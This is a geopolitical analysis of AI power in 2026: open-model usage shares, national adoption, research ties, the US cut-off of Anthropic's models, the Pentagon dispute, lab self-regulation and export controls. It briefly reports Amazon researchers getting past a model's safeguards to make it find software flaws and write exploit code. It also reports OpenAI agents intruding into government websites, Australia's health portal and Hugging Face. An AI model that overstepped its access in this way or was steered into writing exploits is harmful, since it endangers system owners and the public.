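Open-weight models have the best public usage records because most developers publish them on one website, Hugging Face, which counts downloads. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading language models from November 2023 to March 2026 and grouped them by where their developers are headquartered. Chinese models reached 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. A year earlier, the American total had been nearly twice the Chinese total.

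They also counted derivatives, which are new models that developers make by adapting a published one. Europe led early on because of Mistral, and 58 percent of new derivatives in January 2024 were based on European models. By February 2026, Europe's share had fallen to 4 percent and China's was 70 percent. Derivatives are better evidence of reliance than downloads because they show that someone has built on the model.

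A download is any request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches the same small model every night adds a download each time, while a bank that downloads a model once and serves a million customers with it adds only one. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are far smaller than frontier models, and Alibaba's Qwen family includes many of these. Among large models, recent American releases from OpenAI and Nvidia had unusually many downloads for their size, so China's lead may be less secure than the totals suggest.

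Lambert and Brand cover only three regions, so their totals exclude Korean and Emirati models. The Decoder reproduces a wider count, which covers 2025 downloads of models less than a year old. Britain, Germany, Switzerland, France, Israel and Spain together accounted for 6.5 percent of those downloads.

| What is counted | China | US | Other countries | No clear country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of leading language models, to March 2026 | 56% | 36% | 8% (Europe only) | – |
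| New derivatives, February 2026 | 70% | 26% | 4% (Europe only) | – |
| Downloads of new models, 2025 | 44% | 28% | 6.5% | 21% |

The last column would be much larger if it covered all models on the site, old and new. Hugging Face (2026) attributes about half of all downloads to individuals and scattered groups with no clear national base. Many of these accounts repackage other people's models, so their share of downloads doesn't necessarily show room for a third force. One of them, Unsloth, is the third-largest source of derivatives on the site, according to a Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes, and many of its versions extend the Qwen family.

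China's lead grew during 2026. By mid-August, Qwen had about 2.05 billion downloads on Hugging Face for the year, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). These counts exclude closed models such as GPT and Claude.

### Traffic on a marketplace

OpenRouter's figures include closed models. The service lets software developers send requests to whichever company's model they choose, and counts the tokens (fragments of words) that each model processes. It handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. Six of the nine busiest models were Chinese, with 111 trillion tokens between them, and the other three were American, with 19 trillion. The remaining 80 trillion went to less-used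 models of any origin, so China's share was at least 53 percent.

American companies also use Chinese models heavily. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-July, Chinese models accounted for 58 percent of the tokens American firms used on OpenRouter. The figure was below 10 percent a year earlier, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026).

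OpenRouter's data exclude most of the market, including anyone who uses ChatGPT, buys Claude directly from Anthropic or runs a model on their own machines. OpenRouter's customers want to compare models and switch between them, so they probably care more about price than most buyers do.

Token counts also overstate cheap models' share of spending. Chinese open models cost 60 to 90 percent less than American ones, an OpenRouter employee says in The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. If Chinese models handled 60 percent of tokens at a fifth of the American price, and American models handled the rest, customers would spend $12 on Chinese models for every $40 on American ones. Chinese models would then earn 23 percent of the revenue.

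Token counts may exaggerate how much work the Chinese models do. A Korean study described in *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (Lee, 2026) found that the Chinese models' output cost about one thirty-fourth as much as that of comparable leading models. Over a full set of benchmark tasks, however, the Chinese models cost about a quarter as much. The most likely reason is that they use more tokens to finish the same job, which would also raise their share on OpenRouter.

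### What countries use

The widest national figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which estimates that 17.8 percent of the world's working-age population used generative AI in early 2026. The UAE came first with 70.1 percent, and the United States was 21st with 31.3 percent. iAfrica reports that South Africa led Africa with 23.1 percent, while Nigeria had 10.1 percent.

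The estimates start from anonymous records of activity on Microsoft's products in 147 economies. Microsoft then adjusts them for access to devices and for use on phones, according to *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The method is presumably weakest where most people have only a phone. It also measures how many people use AI, not whose AI they use, so a country could rank first while depending entirely on foreign models.

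Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates DeepSeek's share of AI use at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. American services are restricted in most of these countries. DeepSeek use was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions, and low in Europe and North America. The figures leave out every other Chinese company, and Microsoft competes with DeepSeek, so they are only a rough guide to China's reach. Because Cuba is under sanctions, its figure is also a poor guide to the rest of Latin America.

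South Korea has the most detailed record. Koreans hardly use DeepSeek's chatbot, and according to Microsoft, their country has more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any other except the United States. But of the 1,845 models that Korean developers published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, Lee reports that 49.3 percent were adapted from Chinese models, 35.9 percent from American ones and 14.9 percent from Korean ones. The Chinese share had been 1.2 percent in 2023.

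The 14.9 percent is the strongest sign of a third source in any of these records, and most of it comes from one company, LG. It is a modest result for a rich country with several AI developers and a government programme supporting them. The count omits companies that pay to use closed models or keep their adapted versions private. Including those that pay for closed models would probably raise the American share.

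Singapore made a similar choice. Its national programme builds SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market* (Ho, 2026) reports that the programme switched its base model from Meta's Llama to Qwen. At the high end of the market, the UAE chose a US supplier instead, agreeing to host OpenAI's Stargate campus. Europe has its own supplier, Mistral, but the fall in its share of derivatives suggests that few developers now build on Mistral's models.

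### Cheap models, widely deployed

China's success with open models stems partly from its shortage of chips, which limits how many foreign customers its companies can serve. Publishing the weights avoids that problem because users can run the models on their own hardware. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that US export controls have pushed China towards this approach, in which cheap models slightly behind the frontier spread through industry at home and abroad. The Chinese government wants AI agents, devices and applications to reach 70 percent "penetration" of the economy by 2027, though Rhodium Group notes that the target is vague.

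The companies also have commercial reasons. Alibaba's Qwen range covers 119 languages and comes in many sizes, so a developer with one graphics card and a bank with a data centre can both find a version that suits their hardware. Some of those users later rent computing power from Alibaba's cloud business. Microsoft says DeepSeek's chatbot is free in Africa and needs no credit card, and that Huawei and telecoms firms have helped promote it there. Rhodium Group expects China to use its position in wireless networks and manufacturing to become the default supplier of AI-equipped factories and devices in developing countries.

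Beijing has made AI part of its diplomacy. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping offered AI as an "international public good" (Lim and Wen, 2026, *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*). The organisation that China launched there had grown from 29 to 38 members by August (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*). Lim and Wen say the divide between open Chinese models and closed American ones did not necessarily begin as a geopolitical plan.

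The strategy's weakness is that a company giving away its best models still needs income to develop new ones. Yicai Global observes that customers still pay foreign rivals for high-value work, and the leading Chinese firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Whether open weights free their users

Nobody abroad can switch off an open-weight model that a government runs on its own machines, whereas access to a closed model can end overnight. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 for all users within days of its launch, and Rhodium Group reports that this strengthened the feeling among companies and middle powers that closed models threaten their sovereignty. Running a copy locally also keeps data away from the developer, which should reassure some of the smaller Korean companies in the survey Lee cites. Four-fifths of the 102 companies surveyed worried about Chinese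 models leaking data.

But a downloaded model falls behind as newer ones are released. On 1 September 2026, Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind the best American model on Epoch AI's index. If a ministry had downloaded it that day and never received a successor, and the frontier kept rising by 14 points a year, the ministry's copy would be about 19 points behind a year later. France's best model, made by Mistral, is 20 points behind now. A country cut off from new Chinese models would therefore take roughly a year to fall as far behind as a country that relied on Mistral.

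Chips are the other limit. A small Qwen model can run on an ordinary computer, but one as large as Kimi K3 needs a rack of AI chips to serve many people, and outside China those usually come from Nvidia. A country that runs Chinese models on American chips therefore depends on China for new models and on the United States for new chips. Either can stop the country from expanding the AI systems it already runs, but can't shut them down.

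A law can also make a model unusable for a company that still has a working copy. Lee quotes a Korean industry official who fears sanctions on models from a particular country, or sudden changes to licences. If Washington banned products built on Qwen, a Korean exporter with American customers might have to rebuild its software.

Llama's decline is more encouraging. In January 2025, Meta's models handled 37 percent of the open-model traffic that Lambert and Brand tracked on OpenRouter. A year later they no longer appeared in the figures. Meta had released few new open models, and users moved to better ones even though Llama was still available. SEA-LION's developers could change its base model because the alternatives were also free to adapt. Open weights make it easier to leave a supplier, provided that another one is still publishing good models. For now, nearly all the realistic alternatives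 are American or Chinese.

### Research ties

Scientific collaboration changes more slowly than software, and it shows where a country's researchers learn and whom they trust. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, April 2026) traces these ties through almost two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021, and 1.2 million papers from other fields that cited them. For each year, it maps two networks of countries, one linked by co-written papers and the other by citations between their papers.

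Raw totals would mislead, because large countries have many joint papers with everyone. In 2021, Italy wrote 198 papers with France and Tunisia wrote only 52, but these were 5 percent of Italy's international papers and 15 percent of Tunisia's. Gallo and colleagues therefore compared the real networks with 500 random ones for each year. On average, the random networks gave each country the same number of partners and the same volume of papers or citations as in reality. The strength of a tie is

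z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation,

where the expected value and the standard deviation come from the random networks. A z above 2 means that two countries work together much more than their size would predict.

Between 2017 and 2021, the United States had ties this strong with 46 countries and China with 17, mostly neighbours and old partners such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The two countries had no such tie with each other. They wrote more joint papers than any other pair of countries, and the number kept rising, but it fell increasingly short of what their size predicted.

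The researchers then examined how each country's ties had changed since 2000. They counted a country as integrating with a power if its z-scores for both joint papers and citations with that power rose. The United Kingdom and Germany, the largest producers of AI research after the two leaders, integrated with the United States but not with China.

| Change from 2000 to 2021 | Countries |
|---|---|
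| Closer to the US, further from China | United Kingdom, Germany |
| Closer to China, further from the US | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Closer to China, no clear trend with the US | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain and others |
| Closer to both | France, Italy, Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |

The table shows how each country's research ties changed, not how strong they are. India moved away from the United States but still worked with it more than chance would predict. Some placements also depend on the method. A second version of the calculation moved Australia into the group that drew closer to both the United States and China. Gallo and colleagues suggest that India may be emerging as a new pole of research, because its output grew quickly while its American ties weakened. That seems premature, because India was also drawing closer to China.

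Europe looks like a better candidate on volume, since the EU and Britain together had more international collaborations than either the United States or China. However, their largest producers did not have strong ties with one another, and those ties were weakening, so Europe lacked the cohesion of a pole. The papers also stop a year before ChatGPT appeared, so they don't show whether the pressure of the past few years has pushed the countries in the last group towards one side.

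### Mixing suppliers and the bipolar view

Most countries with good records use both American and Chinese AI. South Korea, a military ally of the United States, uses American chatbots and builds on Chinese models. American companies also use both, which suggests that price often matters more than allegiance. According to Rhodium Group, the usual arrangement is to use closed frontier models for the hardest work and cheap open ones for routine tasks. Countries that rely on one side, such as Belarus and Cuba, often have restricted access to the other. In these records, no country other than the United States and China relies mainly on a home-grown system.

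These records support the view that there are two poles. A country that uses both American and Chinese AI is evidence for two, and the share held by Europe, a possible third, has fallen since 2024. But the records count against the further claim that two poles must produce two camps. Half of Korea's new models are built on Chinese ones, which would not be the case if that claim were already true.

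When countries use both American and Chinese AI, the two-way balance may also become steadier. A threat to cut off a country's AI is less frightening if the country can switch to the other supplier, so each power gains less by making it. This protection is weakest at the frontier, where no Chinese model can yet replace the best American one.

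## What happened when governments put pressure on labs and countries

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two best models from foreign users. A few months earlier, it had punished the company for refusing a demand from the Pentagon. In the autumn the leading labs set limits on their own work, and China drafted controls on AI exports alongside the American controls on chips. These events are a better test of independence than benchmark scores or chip counts because they show who gave way to whom.

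### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos went only to a few organisations that defend important software, through Project Glasswing. Some allies had reason to expect access to Mythos. Winter-Levy and his co-authors recount that Anthropic had announced, less than two weeks before the cut-off, that it was extending access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries.

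Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, that barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) notes that this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or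 other countries of concern would use the models, as Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports.

The US government had used this kind of power before, mainly on chips. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 law as the most likely basis for the directive. The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. The department had regularly sent these letters to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but had never used one to shut out all foreigners.

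Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 partners that the government had approved by name, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company did this at the government's request and doesn't want such a process to become the long-term default. Winter-Levy and his co-authors write that the government "barred" a public release. The two descriptions may not differ much in practice, because OpenAI had just seen what happened when Anthropic turned down a request.

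| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | General public | A few Glasswing partners | Not yet released |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Over 100 US companies and agencies | About 20 approved partners |
| From 1 July | General public | US organisations, with foreign partners waiting | Approved partners, then the public |

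The government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic conceded more than the government did. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. The company also promised officials earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them and a share of its computing power. In return, it regained most of what it had on 9 June. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

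Anthropic had a financial reason to settle. It was preparing to go public, and Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the risk of the government turning off its models could hinder the offering.

The order probably did little to improve security. Anthropic repeated Amazon's test on several of its own weaker models, two OpenAI models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* also notes that the best Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable does, so anyone the order shut out had an alternative that Washington could not restrict.

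The cut-off also seemed inconsistent with the administration's own policy. On 2 June, Trump had signed an executive order under which labs could *voluntarily* show new models to the government for up to 30 days before release. Critics quoted in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) call the result an informal licensing system. Such a system has no published criteria or appeal process, so a lab cannot know in advance what it must do to release a model.

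### What the allies could do about it

Allied governments asked for access. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that Emmanuel Macron, the French president, led talks on supplying the most advanced models through "trusted partners" at the G7 summit he hosted in Evian that week, and discussed options with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Other European politicians reacted more angrily. Shamir's *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists politicians who rarely agree, from the French centrist Gabriel Attal to the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders, all calling for AI sovereignty. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treats the order as a further step towards making such cut-offs normal.

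They also had substitutes. The order left Anthropic's older models available, and the European Commission said on 1 July that it had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber while it negotiated for Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

But they had no part in the decision. Only the Commerce Department could lift the controls, and it was negotiating with Anthropic, not with them. When it began to ease the controls, it restored access for American companies and agencies first. The EU had joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain coalition, only the week before Fable returned, so membership did not bring access to Mythos. Omran Sharaf, the UAE's assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, told Axios that partners should help set such controls "rather than having something that gets imposed".

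No ally appears to have threatened retaliation, such as holding back the Dutch machines that chipmakers need. Withholding the machines would have taken months to hurt anyone, and the models were unavailable for less than three weeks.

Foreign users may have regained Fable quickly because Anthropic couldn't tell them from Americans. The order therefore also cut off American companies, which made it harder for Washington to keep in place. If the labs learn to check nationality reliably, a future order could spare Americans, and the allies would lose this accidental protection.

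### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's relations with the government were already bad by June. The US military had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

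A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that work without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. So the argument was mainly about who decides. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Anthropic's leaders on 24 February that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" his department.

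Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing goods needed for national security, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The California court later pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

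Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

The military kept using Claude in the meantime, including in the operations in Iran that Segal cites. It may also have used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns about this with Palantir, a military software contractor. The Pentagon later cited an Anthropic executive's questions about an operation as a reason to distrust the company, although Amodei had told officials that Anthropic had no objection.

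Other officials' behaviour suggests that they did not expect sabotage. The ban allowed up to six months for removing Claude. On 4 March, two days after writing the memorandum that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". In April, according to news reports that the court cites, the National Security Agency began using Mythos.

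Hegseth had relied on two different laws, and a different court reviewed each.

| | Military procurement law (section 3252) | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions count | An adversary's | Any person's |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also covers manipulating a product to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
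| Ruling | Set aside on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September, by two votes to one |

The California court found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violated the company's right to free speech. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

The majority in Washington said it didn't matter whether Anthropic meant harm, because the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had shown that it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The judges replied that the military will need new versions and that Anthropic shapes each of them in training. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

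The two rulings can both stand because the laws define risk differently, but the courts disagree about what happened. The California court saw retaliation for speech, while the appeals court saw a customer dropping a supplier that had refused an essential contract term. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to forbid every contractor from dealing with Anthropic, as Hegseth tried to do in February.

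On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has overturned rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

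Neither side has given way. Anthropic kept its two restrictions and lost the Pentagon as a customer, but it could afford the loss. It told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but in May investors valued it at $965 billion. The Pentagon could also manage without Anthropic, because other labs were willing to take its place. Within hours of the February ban, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon with AI. Employees of OpenAI and Google later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but only in a personal capacity.

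### The labs' own decisions in autumn 2026

On 29 September, about 20 executives and investors had lunch at the White House and signed what they called a "morally binding" commitment, which Trump also signed. Amodei was there, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. As Görgen (2026) describes it in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, the commitment encourages companies to put controls on models during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions into other people's systems, and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to an independent committee, which Zuckerberg explained would be each company's own board of directors. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that breaks the commitment.

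These terms were generous, given the events of the previous weeks. OpenAI had confirmed that its AI agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the agency that regulates American financial markets. Outside researchers had found the intrusions, which the company had missed. Another OpenAI agent had broken into the portal of Australia's public health system in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Australia is a close American ally, but the White House agreement gave it no right to earlier notice of future intrusions.

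Görgen concludes that self-regulation, until then a bet by the companies, had become state policy. This describes the agreement fairly, but the government gave up no power, because the commitment isn't law and the Commerce Department can still send another letter like the one in June.

Anthropic went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what people intend). It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own capabilities research. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which appears to have been the company's own choice.

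The same day, Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, from The Next Web, reports that their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, then

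perplexity = e^(average of −ln p).

A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity means a better model, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, offering to cooperate but arguing that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also argued that a floor on perplexity would push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. A lab could then stay above the floor while its models became much better at hacking, for example. Both companies wanted to pace progress, but they disagreed on how to measure it.

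Anthropic could delay its own training without government involvement, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Its competitors kept working. An agreement among all the leading labs would do more, but agreeing to restrict their products may break antitrust law, so they would probably need the government's consent. They would also need someone to enforce the limits. Three of the labs have been planning their own standards body since July, and, according to Görgen, Altman told employees that the labs would have to create it without the government. The body could write rules for its members, but Chinese labs would not have to follow them.

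The White House agreement was delegation, and the training delay was a company policy with a small effect. OpenAI's limits are still a proposal. The labs would need both the US and Chinese governments to bind the whole industry.

### Export controls between the United States and China

American policy on chips has been inconsistent. The Biden administration drew up a worldwide rule on the spread of AI technology, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have burdened American companies. Controls on sales to China continued, though Washington now licenses some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. Beijing has mostly kept the H200 out.

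Writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Polyakova concludes that the controls may be slowing China but are not stopping it. Polyakova cites a forecast that Huawei could meet half of China's demand for compute by 2028. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei's output will be about 1 percent of Nvidia's that year if it cannot get foreign memory. If that output met half of China's demand, the total demand would equal only about 2 percent of Nvidia's output, which is far too low for a country that already has about a tenth of the world's compute. Either Huawei will get much more memory than Epoch AI assumes, or the first forecast counts only a small part of what Chinese companies would buy if they could. Polyakova's stronger evidence is that a state-backed Chinese firm has begun to produce lithography machines, though of a type less advanced than the best Dutch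 ones.

China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, a developer would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of these technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

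Few foreign users would notice the draft rules. A Korean company that has built a product on Qwen would keep its copy, and a student using DeepSeek's app would see no change. The rules would matter more to a Chinese lab that wanted to install an unpublished model in a foreign data centre or move its know-how abroad. They look designed more to keep technology in China than to punish the United States.

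China could do more damage by ending open releases altogether, because American companies rely on them. Polyakova mentions a letter in which more than 270 American companies praised open-weight models for encouraging competition and lowering costs. She also writes that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the people cleaning up needed a capable model with relaxed safety limits, and the one that worked was China's GLM-5.2. But American companies could keep using the copies they have while they looked for replacements, and China would lose the main way its models spread abroad.

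The United States and China can each put more pressure on the other through supply chains than through models. The United States can withhold advanced chips, and China can withhold the rare earths that chipmakers need. Both have done much less harm than they could. Washington licenses some chip sales, and Beijing's draft exempts open models. This restraint fits the bipolar view, since each side expects the other to survive the pressure and retaliate. Despite several years of chip controls, a harder test than any middle power has faced, China's best model was still only four to six months behind in mid-2026.

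### Whether the labs are a pole of their own

Segal argues for treating the labs as powers in their own right, first because of their spending. He quotes OpenAI researchers who think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every country. The June episode adds evidence about expertise, since the government learned of the weakness in Fable from another company's research and needed Anthropic's engineers to fix it. The labs also control access to their models. Before Washington intervened, Anthropic had decided which organisations could use Mythos and which foreign governments to offer it to. At Evian, Macron negotiated with Amodei and Altman as well as with heads of government.

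The same events are equally good evidence against counting the labs as a third pole. Anthropic took two models offline worldwide on the evening it received a single government letter, even though it publicly disagreed with the letter. The company's headquarters, its main investors and most of the chips it uses are in the United States. It could not easily escape by moving, because Washington also controls exports of the chips it would need. The labs also do not act together. OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon made it easier for the government to punish Anthropic. A coalition of middle powers would not count as a pole if its members took each other's contracts in a crisis, and the labs should meet the same test.

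Anthropic said no to the Pentagon and has done well since, but its main protection was an American court applying the US Constitution. That protection gives Anthropic rights against its government, as many American companies have, but not a separate base of power. The September ruling showed that a different court could interpret those rights more narrowly.

Chinese labs have less room to refuse. Segal points to the Communist Party's command over them and to military-civil fusion, a plan that speeds the flow of technologies such as AI to the armed forces. When Beijing held back H200 chips from companies that were short of computing power, none is known to have challenged the decision publicly. It is hard to imagine a Chinese lab suing the defence ministry over how the army uses its model, or winning if it did. Companies may resist quietly, but foreigners rarely see them depart from Beijing's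 policy.

Segal counts the stability of this relationship among China's advantages in the AI competition. He warns that if Washington politicises its own relationship with the labs, foreign partners may start to distrust American technology. There were signs of this by July. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian lab Cohere, told Axios that governments had decided to work with American AI where they could and to "build around what we can't". Cohere would gain if governments built around American AI, so Bhadelia is not a neutral source, but the European Commission and the UAE were making similar complaints.

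On balance, the labs are part of the American pole, though Washington does not fully control them. It can stop them from selling a model abroad much more easily than it can make them supply one on terms they reject. This makes the United States a less predictable partner than a country where either the state or the companies were clearly in charge. A foreign government that relies on Claude or GPT can lose access because the company objects to how it uses the model or because the Commerce Department does not want it to have the model. If Washington and Beijing ever negotiated limits on AI, American officials would be making promises about labs whose staff understand the technology better than the officials do, and which have shown that they are willing to sue the government.

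## Attempts to build a third centre of AI power

The June 2026 cut-off gave governments outside the United States and China a concrete reason to want their own AI, but many were already working on it. Several have paid for national models and computing centres, which produce useful AI but run mostly on American chips. Proposals to build a frontier model together have not been carried out, and most of the countries that such a project would need have joined a US-led coalition.

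### India and the Gulf

India has 1.4 billion people and many engineers but little capital to spare, while the UAE has few people and very large sovereign wealth funds. Joshi (2026) compared the two countries for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute, in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* and concluded that full AI sovereignty is out of reach for both.

India's government launched its IndiaAI Mission in 2024. The country's sovereign AI sector has since raised over $5.5 billion, spread across 1,700 firms. That averages about $3.2 million per firm, far too little to train a large model. In early 2026 the mission's computing facility had 38,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual chips for AI), all from American firms.

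Indian developers have done best with languages that the leading labs serve badly. Sarvam, a government-backed project, serves them without needing a frontier model. It covers all 22 national languages and works with speech as well as text. People in villages can use it to get medical advice or book a doctor through WhatsApp on a slow connection.

The UAE has reportedly spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024. It works mainly through G42, a company whose chairman is also the country's national security adviser. G42 at first used both American and Chinese technology. In 2023 the Biden administration put the UAE on an export restrictions list because of its ties to Chinese firms, and the country then cut back on Chinese technology and moved closer to American companies. According to Joshi, this made the UAE more reliant on Washington instead of Beijing. The UAE has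 some bargaining power because it invests in American firms and hosts their computers, but it changed course under pressure that a third centre of AI power would have been able to resist.

Saudi Arabia is a weaker candidate. Joshi places the UAE ahead of the other Gulf states in building data centres and attracting foreign investment. He mentions Saudi Arabia mainly as a country that might, over the next decade, be able to afford specialised national models like India's.

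India and the UAE have also worked together. During the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, G42, an Emirati university and the American chip company Cerebras agreed to build a supercomputer in India. The UAE will pay for it, Cerebras will supply the chips, and Indian law will govern the data. The machine will perform 8 × 10^18 calculations a second, equivalent to roughly 4,000 to 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips, depending on the precision of the calculations. The American data centre Colossus 2 has the equivalent of more than a million H100s.

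Joshi calls this arrangement "managed interdependence" and thinks other countries could copy it. G42 already plans to build and run similar facilities for other governments. A country that buys from G42 can set its own rules for data, but it depends on G42 for the facilities and still needs the US government's permission for further shipments of chips.

### Japan and South Korea

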